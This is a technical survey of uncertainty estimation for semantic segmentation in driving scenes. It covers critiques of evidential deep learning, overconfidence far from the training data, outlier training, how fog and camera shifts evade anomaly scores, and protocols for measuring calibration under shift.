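Suppose two evidential networks both output $\alpha = (101, 1, 1)$ for road, sidewalk and car on every clear-weather road pixel. On a foggy road, network A outputs (2, 1, 1) and network B outputs (1, 80, 1). Network A still labels the pixel as road, with an appropriately high uncertainty $u$ of 0.75. Network B labels it as sidewalk with a probability of 98% and an uncertainty of only 0.04. If the two networks agree on all the other training pixels, their training losses are equal. Testing them on more clear-weather images would not distinguish them either.

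In practice, much of what a network learns from clear images carries over to fog, so its output there is not arbitrary. How it carries over depends on the architecture, on regularisation (any part of the training procedure that favours some weights over others that fit equally well) and on chance, such as the random starting weights. The members of a deep ensemble share an architecture and a training set, so they differ only by chance.

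### Confidence far from the training data

ReLU networks, a widely used architecture, produce extreme confidence on extreme inputs, whatever the training set, as Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. These networks are built from units that pass on positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero.

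Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of convex regions. Within each region, the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant, $z = Vx + a$. If an input $x$ is multiplied by a growing factor $t$, the result eventually stays inside one region. From then on, the gap between the logits of classes $k$ and $j$ is

$$z_k - z_j = t\,(v_k - v_j)^\top x + (a_k - a_j)$$

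where $v_k$ is row $k$ of $V$. The leading class pulls away from the others in proportion to $t$, so its confidence approaches 1. This happens for almost every starting input, provided that no two rows of $V$ are identical, and a normally trained network is very unlikely to break that condition.

With two classes and a gap of $g$ between their logits, the confidence is $1/(1+e^{-g})$, so a gap of 2 gives 0.881. If scaling up the input raises the gap to 20, the confidence becomes 0.999999998, even though no training example is near the scaled input. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all logits by a constant, only moves the overconfidence to larger inputs. Dividing by 10 brings the gap back to 2, but making the input another ten times larger raises it to about 20 again.

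Hein and colleagues contrast this with radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of terms that shrink with distance from each training example. Far from all the examples, every logit approaches zero, so the classes become equally probable. Both kinds of network can train on the same images with the same cross-entropy loss, so the architecture causes their opposite behaviour far from the training data.

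The theorem concerns inputs scaled towards infinity, so it does not apply directly to fog or nightfall. Fog shifts pixel values towards a pale grey and nightfall towards zero, both within a fixed range, usually from 0 to 1. Hein and colleagues acknowledged this limit and tested what happens inside the range. They scaled up random noise until an image classifier reached 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of 8.1 for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. After they forced the values back into the valid range, confidence remained above 95% for 99.9% of the noise images. Extreme overconfidence is therefore possible with valid pixel values, though these images do not resemble street scenes.

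The effect was milder on ordinary photographs. The same network had an average confidence of 0.949 on CIFAR-10 test images and 0.764 on CIFAR-100, a set of similar photographs showing other classes. The lower figure is still far above 0.1, the confidence a network should have when it cannot distinguish between the ten classes it was trained on. Confidence was also higher on unscaled noise, at 0.825, than on the CIFAR-100 photographs.

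### What labels can teach about evidence

Evidential networks have a separate output for epistemic uncertainty, but this output is hard to train directly with a loss because training labels provide little information about what its value should be, even on familiar images.

Labels do provide information about probabilities. If half of the training pixels with a certain appearance are road, a network minimises the cross-entropy loss by giving road a probability of 0.5. An evidential network must also output a distribution $Q$ over the possible probabilities, and the data contain no examples of a correct $Q$. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, analysed a common loss that averages an ordinary loss $L_1$ over $Q$:

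$$L_2(Q, y) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}\big[L_1(\theta, y)\big]$$

For the half-road pixels, with cross-entropy as $L_1$ and a Beta distribution as $Q$, the expected loss is as follows.

| $(\alpha, \beta)$ | Total evidence | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1.000 |
| (10, 10) | 20 | 0.719 |
| (100, 100) | 200 | 0.696 |
| limit | infinite | 0.693 |

The loss keeps falling as the evidence grows, so it is lowest when the network predicts with complete certainty that the probability is exactly 0.5. This is true whether the network has trained on ten such pixels or ten million. Bengs and colleagues prove this for every convex $L_1$, including cross-entropy and squared error.

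Many evidential methods therefore add a penalty for moving away from a flat distribution $Q_0$, under which all probabilities are equally plausible:

$$L_2(Q, y) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}\big[L_1(\theta, y)\big] + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, Q_0)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far $Q$ is from $Q_0$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Bengs and colleagues say that, as the training set grows, such a loss should make uncertainty shrink on average and $Q$ converge on the true probability. They argue that $Q$ fails to converge if $\lambda$ is too large, and that uncertainty fails to shrink if $\lambda$ is too small.

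In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) found that both proofs wrongly take the differential entropy of a point mass to be 0 instead of minus infinity. Once they correct this error, the theorem about small $\lambda$ no longer holds, but the failure to converge affects every positive $\lambda$.

Their own theorem gives the exact output that training aims for. With cross-entropy as $L_1$ and a Dirichlet distribution as $Q$, it is

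$$\alpha(x) = \alpha_0 + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\eta(x)$$

where $\alpha_0$ is a vector of ones and $\eta(x)$ contains the true class probabilities at $x$. The size of the training set does not appear. With three classes and $\lambda = 0.01$, a pixel that is certainly road has a target of (101, 1, 1), and a pixel that is equally likely to be road or sidewalk has a target of (51, 51, 1). The total is 103 in both cases, so $u$ is 0.029 for every familiar pixel, however many images the developers collect. Reducing $\lambda$ to 0.0001 lowers $u$ to 0.0003 without adding any knowledge.

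The theorem assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to minimize the loss, but experiments on real images showed the same pattern. When Shen and colleagues trained evidential classifiers on increasingly large samples, accuracy rose while epistemic uncertainty stayed nearly constant. Their formula describes only inputs that the training distribution can produce, and the loss sets no target for a foggy pixel outside that distribution.

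The simulations by Bengs and colleagues, in which uncertainty shrinks with more data, seem to use a different loss from the one above. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the entropy of $Q$ falls from 6.53 bits after 100 coin tosses to 1.58 after 100,000. The entropy is also 6.53 bits with $\lambda = 10$ and 10,000 tosses, so the results seem to depend only on the number of tosses divided by $\lambda$. A penalty counted once for the whole data set would produce this pattern, as in ordinary Bayesian inference. The loss above applies the penalty to every example, so the penalty's influence doesn't fade with more data. Developers could reduce $\lambda$ as the data set grows, but Bengs and colleagues object that the developers would then be controlling the uncertainty from outside.

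### Could a better loss help?

The same three researchers later considered all losses that compare a predicted $Q$ with observed labels. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, define the expected loss of reporting $\hat Q$ while believing $Q$ as

$$S_2(\hat Q, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{p\sim Q}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim p}\big[L_2(\hat Q, Y)\big]\Big]$$

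Some researchers conclude that there seems to be no meaningful loss that rewards an honest report of $Q$ the way cross-entropy rewards honest probabilities.

Suppose one learner assigns all its belief to a road probability of 0.5, so its mutual information is zero, while another splits its belief equally between probabilities of 0 and 1, so its mutual information is at the maximum. Both predict road half the time, so any report $\hat Q$ has the same expected loss for both. No loss that compares a report with a label can therefore make each learner's own belief its uniquely best report. This includes Prior2Former's evidential loss, which compares a predicted Beta distribution with a label.

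Shen and colleagues reply that the result covers only losses of this form. If developers can construct a target distribution, for example from the predictions of several separately trained networks, they can train a single network to reproduce it. This avoids the problem with labels, but the single network then depends on how well the other networks represent uncertainty and on which images it is trained to copy them.

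A target distribution is also useful for testing. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, propose one based on repeated training. Draw a new training set $D_N$ of size $N$ from the same source, train an ordinary network on it, and record the probability $\theta_{D_N}(x)$ that it predicts for input $x$. Over many repetitions, the predictions form the reference distribution:

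$$q_N(\theta \mid x) = P\big(\theta_{D_N}(x) = \theta\big)$$

The spread of predictions across networks trained on different samples of the data is wide where the prediction depends heavily on which examples were in the training set. Jürgens and colleagues do not call this spread the true epistemic uncertainty, because it changes with the architecture and the training procedure. It can also be narrow where every network extrapolates in the same wrong way.

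One experiment tested evidential learning against a reference distribution on a problem with one input and two classes. The training inputs lay between 0 and 0.5, while the test inputs ran from 0 to 1, so half the test range had no training data. The experiment estimated the reference distribution by resampling the training set 100 times, using sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 examples.

Without a penalty, the averaged loss that Bengs and colleagues analysed gave almost complete certainty, as the theory predicts. The evidence was still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. Adding the penalty widened the predicted distributions, but they remained far from the reference, especially in the half without data. Changing $\lambda$ did not remove the mismatch.

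Some evidential methods instead average the probabilities before computing the loss. For classification, this loss depends only on the ratios of the $\alpha_c$, so (4, 2) and (400, 200) give the same loss for every label. The loss therefore doesn't determine the amount of evidence, even on training pixels. In 40 runs on the same data with different starting weights, the average evidence varied widely, and adding a penalty reduced the variation substantially.

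Jürgens and colleagues say the penalty sets an "uncertainty budget". For a given $\lambda$, the total uncertainty over the training inputs is fixed, regardless of the reference distribution. Their theorem is fairly weak, since it shows only that, for any data source, the learned distribution differs from the reference distribution for some $\lambda$ and some input. The formula from Shen and colleagues is stronger evidence, because a target that does not depend on the number of examples cannot match a reference distribution that narrows as examples are added.

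### Can relative scores still work?

To detect an unfamiliar object, an uncertainty score only has to be higher on that object than elsewhere. Jürgens and colleagues make this point and suggest that it probably explains why evidential methods detect out-of-distribution inputs well. They speculate that the scores may act as estimates of how common a feature vector is, but say that more research is needed to establish this.

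Shen and colleagues likewise recommend treating evidential networks as detectors of unfamiliar inputs. If training pushes total evidence towards a large constant on familiar inputs, a low total suggests that an input may be unfamiliar. In their tests on CIFAR-10, detection improved as $\lambda$ decreased and the constant increased, even though the amount of knowledge stayed the same. The survey by Gao and colleagues is more favourable and presents evidential learning as a way to get reliable uncertainty estimates with little extra computation.

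The reply holds only if the network produces less evidence for unfamiliar inputs, and the training loss does not require that either. Results from a driving benchmark suggest how much this can vary. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification for Bird's Eye View Segmentation*, tested networks that combine several camera images into a labelled overhead map of the vehicle's surroundings. The unknown objects were motorcycles in real recordings from nuScenes and deer in scenes from the CARLA driving simulator.

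Yu and colleagues also propose a new loss in response to the critique by Bengs and colleagues. It averages $-(1-p_y)^\gamma \log p_y$ over the Dirichlet distribution, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class. The factor $(1-p_y)^\gamma$ gives less weight to pixels that the network already labels correctly with high confidence, so training pushes the network less to keep adding evidence.

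The table shows the AUROC for separating pixels of unknown objects from all other pixels when training included no outlier data. Lift-Splat-Shoot and Cross-View Transformer are two architectures for building the map.

| Data set | Architecture | Usual evidential loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | Lift-Splat-Shoot | 0.717 | 0.518 |
| nuScenes | Cross-View Transformer | 0.661 | 0.683 |
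| CARLA | Lift-Splat-Shoot | 0.620 | 0.535 |
| CARLA | Cross-View Transformer | 0.685 | 0.748 |

The new loss improved calibration on ordinary nuScenes images with both architectures, but it made detection of unknown objects worse with one architecture and better with the other. We would expect this if the loss controls the output on familiar pixels and the architecture strongly influences it elsewhere, although a comparison of two architectures cannot establish it.

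Sampling several predictions did not help on this benchmark. With the variance of the predictions as the score, ensembles of three networks had AUROCs between 0.385 and 0.537, and Monte Carlo dropout had AUROCs between 0.317 and 0.441. An AUROC below 0.5 means the score was usually lower on unknown objects than elsewhere. One possible reason is that the networks' predictions varied mainly at the outlines of known vehicles and consistently classified the unknown object as background.

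### What outlier data adds

Outlier data supplies the missing target. Prior networks, an early method of this kind, output a Dirichlet distribution like the evidential methods but add a term for outliers to the loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\Big[D\big(\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha_0 + \nu e_y),\, \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha(x))\big)\Big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outlier}}\Big[D\big(\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha_0),\, \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha(x))\big)\Big]$$

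$D$ measures the difference between two distributions, $e_y$ is a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\nu$ sets the evidence for a familiar pixel. With $\nu = 100$, a road pixel has a target of (101, 1, 1) and an outlier has a target of (1, 1, 1), which represents no evidence. Network B from the start of this section would now have a high loss if the outliers included foggy roads.

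Gao and colleagues classify prior networks separately from evidential methods because they regard the Dirichlet distribution as a prior in one case and a posterior in the other. Shen and colleagues show that this distinction matters less than it seems, since a common version of the prior-network loss is equivalent to PostNet's loss without the outlier term.

In the benchmark by Yu and colleagues, adding bicycles as outliers when training Lift-Splat-Shoot on nuScenes with the usual evidential loss raised the AUROC for detecting motorcycles as unknown objects from 0.717 to 0.889. Average precision rose from 0.00075 to 0.315. Unknown objects cover so few pixels that almost all of a detector's alarms can be false even at an AUROC of 0.717. Calibration on the known classes changed little, with expected calibration error falling from 0.0043 to 0.0034.

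Bicycles resemble motorcycles, so Yu and colleagues also tried a less similar test object. They trained on traffic cones, movable objects and motorcycles, and tested on barriers. The AUROC was 0.862 and the average precision 0.192, both lower than before, though barriers may be harder to detect. The benefit extends beyond near-identical objects, but all of these outliers are found on or near a road.

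The limits of training on outliers are easier to see when the outliers differ greatly from the test images. Hein and colleagues trained classifiers on equal numbers of CIFAR-10 photographs and noise images, with a loss that pushed confidence on the noise towards 0.1. The table gives the average confidence with and without the noise training.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Training with noise |
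|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 0.949 | 0.946 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 |

The training worked perfectly on noise and carried over well to house numbers, but it had almost no effect on photographs of unfamiliar objects and rooms. It also failed on noise images that Hein and colleagues had altered slightly to make the network confident. Training on altered noise reduced confidence on those images to 0.112, but confidence on CIFAR-100 returned to 0.764.

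A target of high uncertainty would be wrong for a change of weather, even if developers had suitable images. If they used foggy streets as outliers, the network would learn to be uncertain about roads and cars it could recognise. Labelled foggy images would avoid this, because the labels show which predictions are right.

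## Why can a detector of strange objects miss a change of weather or camera?

A deer on the road differs from the pixels around it. Fog changes all the pixels together, and each may still resemble something in the training set. A score that detects the deer can therefore stay low in fog, even where the network mislabels the road. Several mechanisms could cause this. Some follow from simple algebra, but the evidence for others is indirect.

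### Feature collapse

Feature collapse, described earlier for a deer and a pedestrian, can also happen to whole images if the network discards the signs of unusual weather. Postels and colleagues assume, without testing it directly, that collapse makes it impossible to detect unfamiliar inputs from high-level features.

Collapse is less harmful for fog than for the deer. If a deer gets the features of a pedestrian, its label is bound to be wrong. If a foggy road pixel gets the features of a clear road pixel, the network labels it as road, and low uncertainty is appropriate. Collapse is harmful when a foggy road pixel gets the features of a clear sidewalk. The output layer then receives the same vector $h$ as for a real sidewalk, so the logits, density and evidence are also the same, and no score computed from $h$ alone can distinguish the two pixels. Monte Carlo dropout has the same limitation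 if the dropout comes after $h$, as in the network of Pavlitska and colleagues. An ensemble is more likely to distinguish them, because its members have separate features that need not all collapse in the same way.

Pan, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *Two at Once*, measured how much appearance information a network keeps. They ran ResNet50, an image classifier, on ordinary photographs and on versions redrawn in the style of Monet, then compared the features at 17 depths. Their measure was the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two Gaussians $A$ and $B$ is

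$$D = \frac{\sigma_A^2 + (\mu_A-\mu_B)^2}{2\sigma_B^2} + \frac{\sigma_B^2 + (\mu_A-\mu_B)^2}{2\sigma_A^2} - 1$$

If both standard deviations are 1, $D$ is simply the squared difference between the means.

The divergence between photographs and paintings shrank in the network's deeper layers. Two sets of photographs showing different objects diverged mainly in the deep layers. The network thus gradually lost information about style and kept information about content. Yet its error rate was 54.5% on the Monet versions, compared with 24.3% on the originals.

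A model could well become overconfident if its features move closer to the familiar ones while its errors more than double. But Pan and colleagues did not measure uncertainty, and the divergence they found was smaller but not zero. Their measure also summarises each channel with one mean and one variance, so it cannot show whether images of one class now have features typical of another. The results therefore demonstrate a partial loss of appearance information, but harmful feature collapse under fog remains a conjecture.

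An experiment by Postels and colleagues indirectly tests whether collapse is the main reason for poor uncertainty. If it were, stronger protection against collapse should help. They trained classifiers on handwritten digits with different strengths of protection and rotated the test digits by up to 180 degrees. Stronger protection clearly improved the ranking of errors only for MIR, the method that reconstructs the input, with a rank correlation of 0.96. For the methods that use spectral normalisation, the relationship was weak or absent. Either collapse was not their main problem or spectral normalisation protects poorly against it. Rotating digits is also an odd test because it can change the correct label, as when a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9.

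A detector may be especially likely to miss a change of camera, because much of the change is in fine noise. Viviers and colleagues argue that encoders act as low-pass filters, which remove fine detail, and that resizing an image can alter this detail before the network receives it. Their detector splits the image into coarse and fine components and learns which fine detail normally goes with which coarse structure. It accurately detected artificial corruptions in small photographs, so the images contained the necessary information. Viviers and colleagues did not test whether segmentation networks discard this information, and they only conjecture that fine detail is enough to detect most sensor faults.

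### Normalisation and augmentation

Some developers remove image-wide information on purpose, so that the network segments a street the same way in any light. Instance normalisation does this separately for each channel of each image:

$$\mathrm{IN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}$$

Here $\mu(x)$ and $\sigma(x)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the channel over that image. If a camera setting changes every value $x$ to $ax + b$ with $a > 0$, the constants cancel. For example, the values 2, 4 and 6 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do 11, 12 and 13. Real fog doesn't cancel completely, because it hides distant objects more than near ones.

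Pan and colleagues tested IBN-Net-b, a version of ResNet50 with instance normalisation at three early points. The table gives error rates in per cent.

| Change to the images | ResNet50 | IBN-Net-b |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.27 | 23.64 |
| 50 added to every colour channel | 28.22 | 23.82 |
| Contrast increased by half | 40.01 | 23.64 |
| Monet style | 54.51 | 50.45 |

Raising the contrast did not change the error rate of IBN-Net-b, as the algebra predicts. An uncertainty score computed after the normalisation should not change either. This is not a problem, because the predictions are just as accurate. The Monet images are more troubling because normalisation removed some of what made them unusual, but most of the additional errors remained.

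The more common batch normalisation instead uses a fixed mean and standard deviation from the training set once training is over, so an unusually dark image still produces unusual values in the later layers. *ATTA* (Gao, Yan and He, 2023) uses this to detect global shifts. At each batch normalisation layer, it measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the test image's statistics and the stored ones, then converts the sum of these divergences into a probability that the image comes from an unfamiliar domain. If a channel has a stored mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1, an image with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 adds 0.82 to the sum. After instance normalisation, every image would have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 and would add nothing.

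They use the probability to mix the stored statistics with the image's own, which raised an anomaly detector's average precision on Road Anomaly from 45.1 to 55.8. An ordinary segmentation network can therefore contain a usable signal of a global shift even if its uncertainty score does not reflect it. But the signal may come from the early layers, so the result does not rule out collapse in the final features.

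Yang, Yu and colleagues (2021) studied a change of sensor in *Reducing the feature divergence of RGB and near-infrared images using Switchable Normalization*, using colour and near-infrared aerial images of farmland. A network trained on colour images reached a mean intersection-over-union of 46.1% on colour images but only 18.3% on near-infrared ones. Adding instance normalisation reduced the divergence between the two sensors' features in most layers. It also improved segmentation from 48.7% to 50.4% when the network was trained on both sensors. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved that the lower divergence caused the improvement. They also did not report whether a normalised network trained on one sensor works on the other, so the lower divergence could mean either that the network handles the new sensor or that the change has become harder to detect.

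Other techniques train the network to ignore changes in style. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) describes selective whitening, which compares the features of an image with those of an altered copy to find the statistics most sensitive to style, then suppresses those statistics during training. Colour and blur augmentation is simpler because the network just trains on altered images with their original labels.

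In *Generalize or Detect?*, Gao and colleagues tested how both techniques affect the detection of unknown objects. One test set uses ACDC scenes in which an image generator painted unknown objects, and the other, MUAD, is synthetic. The false alarm rate is the percentage of normal pixels flagged when the threshold catches 95% of anomalous pixels.

| Training | ACDC: false alarms | ACDC: mean IoU | MUAD: false alarms | MUAD: mean IoU |
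|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.5 | 46.9 | 72.8 | 29.5 |
| Colour and blur augmentation | 72.8 | 48.6 | 81.1 | 29.4 |
| Selective whitening | 62.7 | 47.4 | 58.6 | 32.2 |

Augmentation made detection worse on both sets, while whitening made it worse on one and better on the other. Average precision for unknown objects was slightly higher on both sets with whitening. These results suggest that training a network to ignore appearance can weaken its response to new objects, but not that it always does.

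They provide less evidence about global shifts. Gao and colleagues report that such training tends to give low uncertainty on both unknown objects and changed appearance. They illustrate this with example images but do not measure how many of the low-uncertainty pixels are wrong. The evidence therefore shows that image-wide statistics are removed, but not how this affects the uncertainty of misclassified pixels.

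Their own method goes further and trains the uncertainty score itself to ignore global shifts. For paired pixels from an original image and a redrawn version, the loss includes

$$\max\big(0,\; \lambda + u_{\text{shifted}} - u_{\text{original}}\big)$$

where $u$ is the uncertainty score and $\lambda$ is a margin. This term pushes uncertainty down on the redrawn image whether or not the network labels the pixel correctly. The method also trains the network to segment the redrawn images, which should reduce the number of errors. Any that remain still get the same push towards low uncertainty.

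### Scores relative to the rest of the image

Some methods judge a pixel by comparing its score with others in the same image. Gao, Yan and He convert a raw score $G_i$ into a probability that pixel $i$ is an outlier:

$$P_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G_i - a)/b}}$$

They fit two Gaussians to the image's scores, one for normal pixels and one for anomalies. The value $a$ is the score where the two curves cross, and $b$ is the standard deviation of all the scores in the image. If fog lowers every score by the same amount, $a$ falls by that amount and $b$ stays the same, so the formula leaves each pixel's probability unchanged.

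In this example, which uses invented numbers, the detector raises an alarm for scores above 0.50. Ordinary pixels are those in known classes.

| | Clear weather | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Score of ordinary pixels | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Score of the anomaly | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary pixels labelled wrongly | 5% | 40% |
| Pixels that raise an alarm | the anomaly | none |

In fog, the anomaly still has the highest score in the image, so the ranking of anomalies looks perfect. But no pixel scores high enough to trigger an alarm, and the ordinary pixels have lower scores than they did without fog, although the model misclassifies them eight times as often.

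Rescaling by the formula above lets the detector find the anomaly again in fog, but it hides the increase in errors on ordinary pixels. Suppose $a$ is 0.45 in clear weather and 0.25 in fog, and $b$ is 0.1 in both. The anomaly then has a probability of 0.82 in both images, and the ordinary pixels have a probability of 0.18 in both. In the method of Gao, Yan and He, the network next trains briefly on the test image. It treats pixels with a probability below 0.3 as known classes and makes their predictions more confident. In this example, that would increase confidence on the ordinary pixels in fog, 40% of which are misclassified.

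Pooling the two images would reveal part of the problem. Within either image, all ordinary pixels have the same score, so the AUROC for separating wrong pixels from correct ones is 0.5. If we pool 100 ordinary pixels from each image, this AUROC falls to 0.25, because most of the errors are in fog, where scores are lowest. But pooling would not reveal the missed anomaly. Both anomalies, at 0.60 and 0.40, still score above every ordinary pixel, so the AUROC for separating anomalies from ordinary pixels remains 1.

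A score can decrease when images are unfamiliar. Viviers and colleagues point out that normalising flows, a family of density models, often give unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than familiar ones.

Many scores do not subtract an image's average. The standardised maximum logit uses statistics from the training set, so a change common to all pixels still affects it. Confidence, mutual information and feature densities do not subtract the image's average either, so they can also reflect such a change unless instance normalisation has already removed it inside the network. Prior2Former's score can miss a different kind of common change, because a factor that multiplies all the evidence cancels out.

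### What anomaly benchmarks leave untested

A method can do well on a benchmark that doesn't test the absolute level of its scores. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark containing the Road Anomaly and Road Obstacles tests. Its main pixel-level measures are average precision and the false-alarm rate at 95% detection. Both depend only on the order of the scores, so subtracting 0.20 from every score or dividing every score by 1,000 would change neither.

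To outline objects, the benchmark needs a threshold. By default, it picks the one with the best results on the test data:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_\delta \; \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision}(\delta) \cdot \text{recall}(\delta)}{\text{precision}(\delta) + \text{recall}(\delta)}$$

Precision is the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous, and recall is the share of anomalous pixels that the detector flags. In the invented example, a threshold of 0.35 perfectly separates anomalous pixels from normal ones in both images. The benchmark would use that threshold and show no failure, but a vehicle with its threshold already set to 0.50 would miss the anomaly in fog.

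The formula uses one threshold for the whole data set, so large differences in scores between images lower the result. If fog had reduced every score in the anomaly's image by 0.40, the anomaly would score 0.20, below the ordinary pixels in clear weather. Chan and colleagues report that a domain shift typically degrades methods based on the statistics of Cityscapes, particularly on the varied road surfaces of their obstacle set. However, Schmidt and colleagues describe the benchmark's code as choosing the best threshold for each image, not one for the whole data set, in which case differences in score level between images would not affect the choice.

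The choice of images and labels limits the benchmark further. Chan and colleagues collected 85 images of night scenes and extreme weather, such as snowstorms, but excluded them from their experiments because of the large shift. Annotators marked regions as void where a strong shift made them ambiguous, and the evaluation ignored those regions. The remaining labels mark only whether a pixel is anomalous or, in the obstacle set, part of an obstacle, so nobody can use them to check whether uncertainty rises where a network mistakes road for sidewalk.

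These choices are reasonable for a test of finding objects, and Chan and colleagues warn against reading the results as a safety guarantee. The benchmark's measures do not test the absolute level of uncertainty. This may have led researchers to choose methods with worse-calibrated uncertainty, but that is a conjecture, since a method that ranks anomalies well may also have well-calibrated probabilities.

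### When the score rises everywhere

The score can also fail in the opposite way, by rising on pixels the network still labels correctly. Suppose light rain raises every score in the invented example by 0.25 and raises the error rate on ordinary pixels from 5% to 8%. Ordinary pixels now score 0.55 and the anomaly 0.85, so every pixel triggers an alarm, and 92% of the alarms on ordinary pixels are false. The ranking of pixels within the image is again unchanged.

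If rain moves a feature vector two standard deviations from its class centre, the DDU density score rises by 2, even if the output layer ignores movement in that direction. Batch normalisation leaves such shifts in place, but instance normalisation may remove them, so the same rain could cause false alarms in one network and go undetected in another. To test this, one could train two networks that differ only in which of these normalisations they use, then compare their scores on correct and wrong pixels in the same rain.

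Training can also make either failure more likely. Gao and colleagues found that models trained to detect outliers were highly uncertain about both unknown objects and changes in appearance, while models trained to generalise tended to have low uncertainty about both. Some models trained for both purposes handled changes of weather but still flagged cars in unusual colours and pedestrians in unusual clothes. Gao, Yan and He also found high scores on known classes after adding artificial smog, colour shifts and blur.

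Missed shifts and false alarms can occur together in one foggy image. Uncertainty can be low on a stretch of road that the network has mislabelled and high on a nearby car that it has labelled correctly. The average score might then look appropriate even though the scores are wrong in both places.

A global shift can make a model overconfident, but it does not always do so. In simulated driving scenes with changing light and rain, Postels and colleagues found that even the softmax entropy of an ordinary network separated wrong pixels from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.854. AUROC measures only how well the entropy ranks pixels, so the entropy could still have been too low overall. The only way to establish whether a particular model is overconfident is to compare its scores with its errors on the same shifted images.

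## How is calibration measured under a shift absent from training?

To measure calibration in fog, researchers need foggy images with a correct label for every pixel. They cannot use those images to train the model or to choose its settings or alarm threshold, because the result would then describe a model already adapted to fog.

### Freezing the model before the test

In the tests by de Jorge and colleagues, every network trained only on Cityscapes, whose training and validation images come from different cities. The team split the validation cities into two groups, using one to adjust the networks' confidence and the other to measure calibration in familiar conditions. They then ran the networks, unchanged, on images from India and from ACDC.

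An uncertainty score usually adds its own settings, such as the dropout rate, the class means and covariances of a density, the constant $\lambda$ in SNGP, or the threshold above which a pixel is flagged. Developers have to set all of these using familiar images too. The random starting weights also affect how a network behaves on unfamiliar images, so Postels and colleagues averaged five training runs for each method.

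The shifts should range from mild to severe, because a score that works in drizzle may fail in a downpour. Software can add blur or noise in fixed steps, but real weather has no such scale. De Jorge and colleagues ranked their real-image shifts by how much accuracy older networks lost on them, which made India milder than ACDC. This ranking is practical but a little circular, since a strange-looking scene that those networks handled well would count as mild. Each condition needs its own calibration result, reported alongside the segmentation error.

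Training on labelled fog obviously breaks this protocol. Other breaches are easier to overlook:

- choosing the temperature, the dropout rate or the best training checkpoint by its results in fog;
- adapting the model to unlabelled images from the new domain;
- setting the alarm threshold on the test images, as the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark does by default, or raising it for data known to be unusual, as Schmidt and colleagues did for Prior2Former.

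Such results can still be informative if researchers label them properly. De Jorge and colleagues adjust confidence on images from the test domain in some runs, but they call these runs oracles and use them to show how much better calibration could be.

ATTA adapts the model to each test image as it arrives, which makes it a borderline case. It needs no foggy images in advance, so a vehicle could use it, but the model being tested is no longer the original frozen model.

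Augmentation can also weaken the claim that a shift was absent from training. *Semantic Segmentation for Urban-Scene Images* (2021) describes Cityscapes training with random changes to hue, brightness, contrast and saturation to imitate different lighting. Such training already includes a mild version of a brightness test. If two uncertainty methods use different augmentation, comparing them partly measures the effect of the augmentation.

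### The test images

*The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) introduced Cityscapes, a dataset of images taken from stereo video. Annotators labelled 5,000 images in fine detail and another 20,000 coarsely. According to *Semantic Segmentation for Urban-Scene Images*, the detailed set has 2,975 training, 500 validation and 1,525 test images.

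The Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences (ACDC) pairs images taken in adverse conditions with images of the same places in normal conditions. A drop in calibration between Cityscapes and ACDC could come from the different places and recording equipment as well as the weather. Comparing calibration on ACDC's normal and adverse images comes closer to isolating the effect of the weather.

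IDD contains street scenes from Hyderabad, Bangalore and their outskirts, so it differs from Cityscapes mainly in location. To keep the label set fixed, de Jorge and colleagues evaluated only pixels of the 19 Cityscapes classes. This makes IDD a cleaner test of a global shift, but the result excludes errors such as confidently labelling a rickshaw as a car.

Cityscapes-C applies 15 corruptions to Cityscapes images, each at five levels of severity. They include three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, simulated snow, frost and fog, and changes such as lower resolution and JPEG compression. The scene and its labels mostly stay the same, so researchers can compare the same pixel before and after corruption.

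Simulators offer similar control with more natural-looking changes. SHIFT is a synthetic driving data set with software for rendering street scenes and their labels under chosen conditions. Postels and colleagues used this software to build the CARLA-C data set. They trained networks on midday scenes from four simulated towns. For the tests, they lowered the sun from 90 degrees above the horizon to 15 in 5-degree steps, then to 5 degrees below it in 1-degree steps because the scene changes quickly around dusk. They also increased the rain in four steps. The training and test images all come from the simulator, so the effect of the changing light is not mixed with the effect of switching from rendered to real images.

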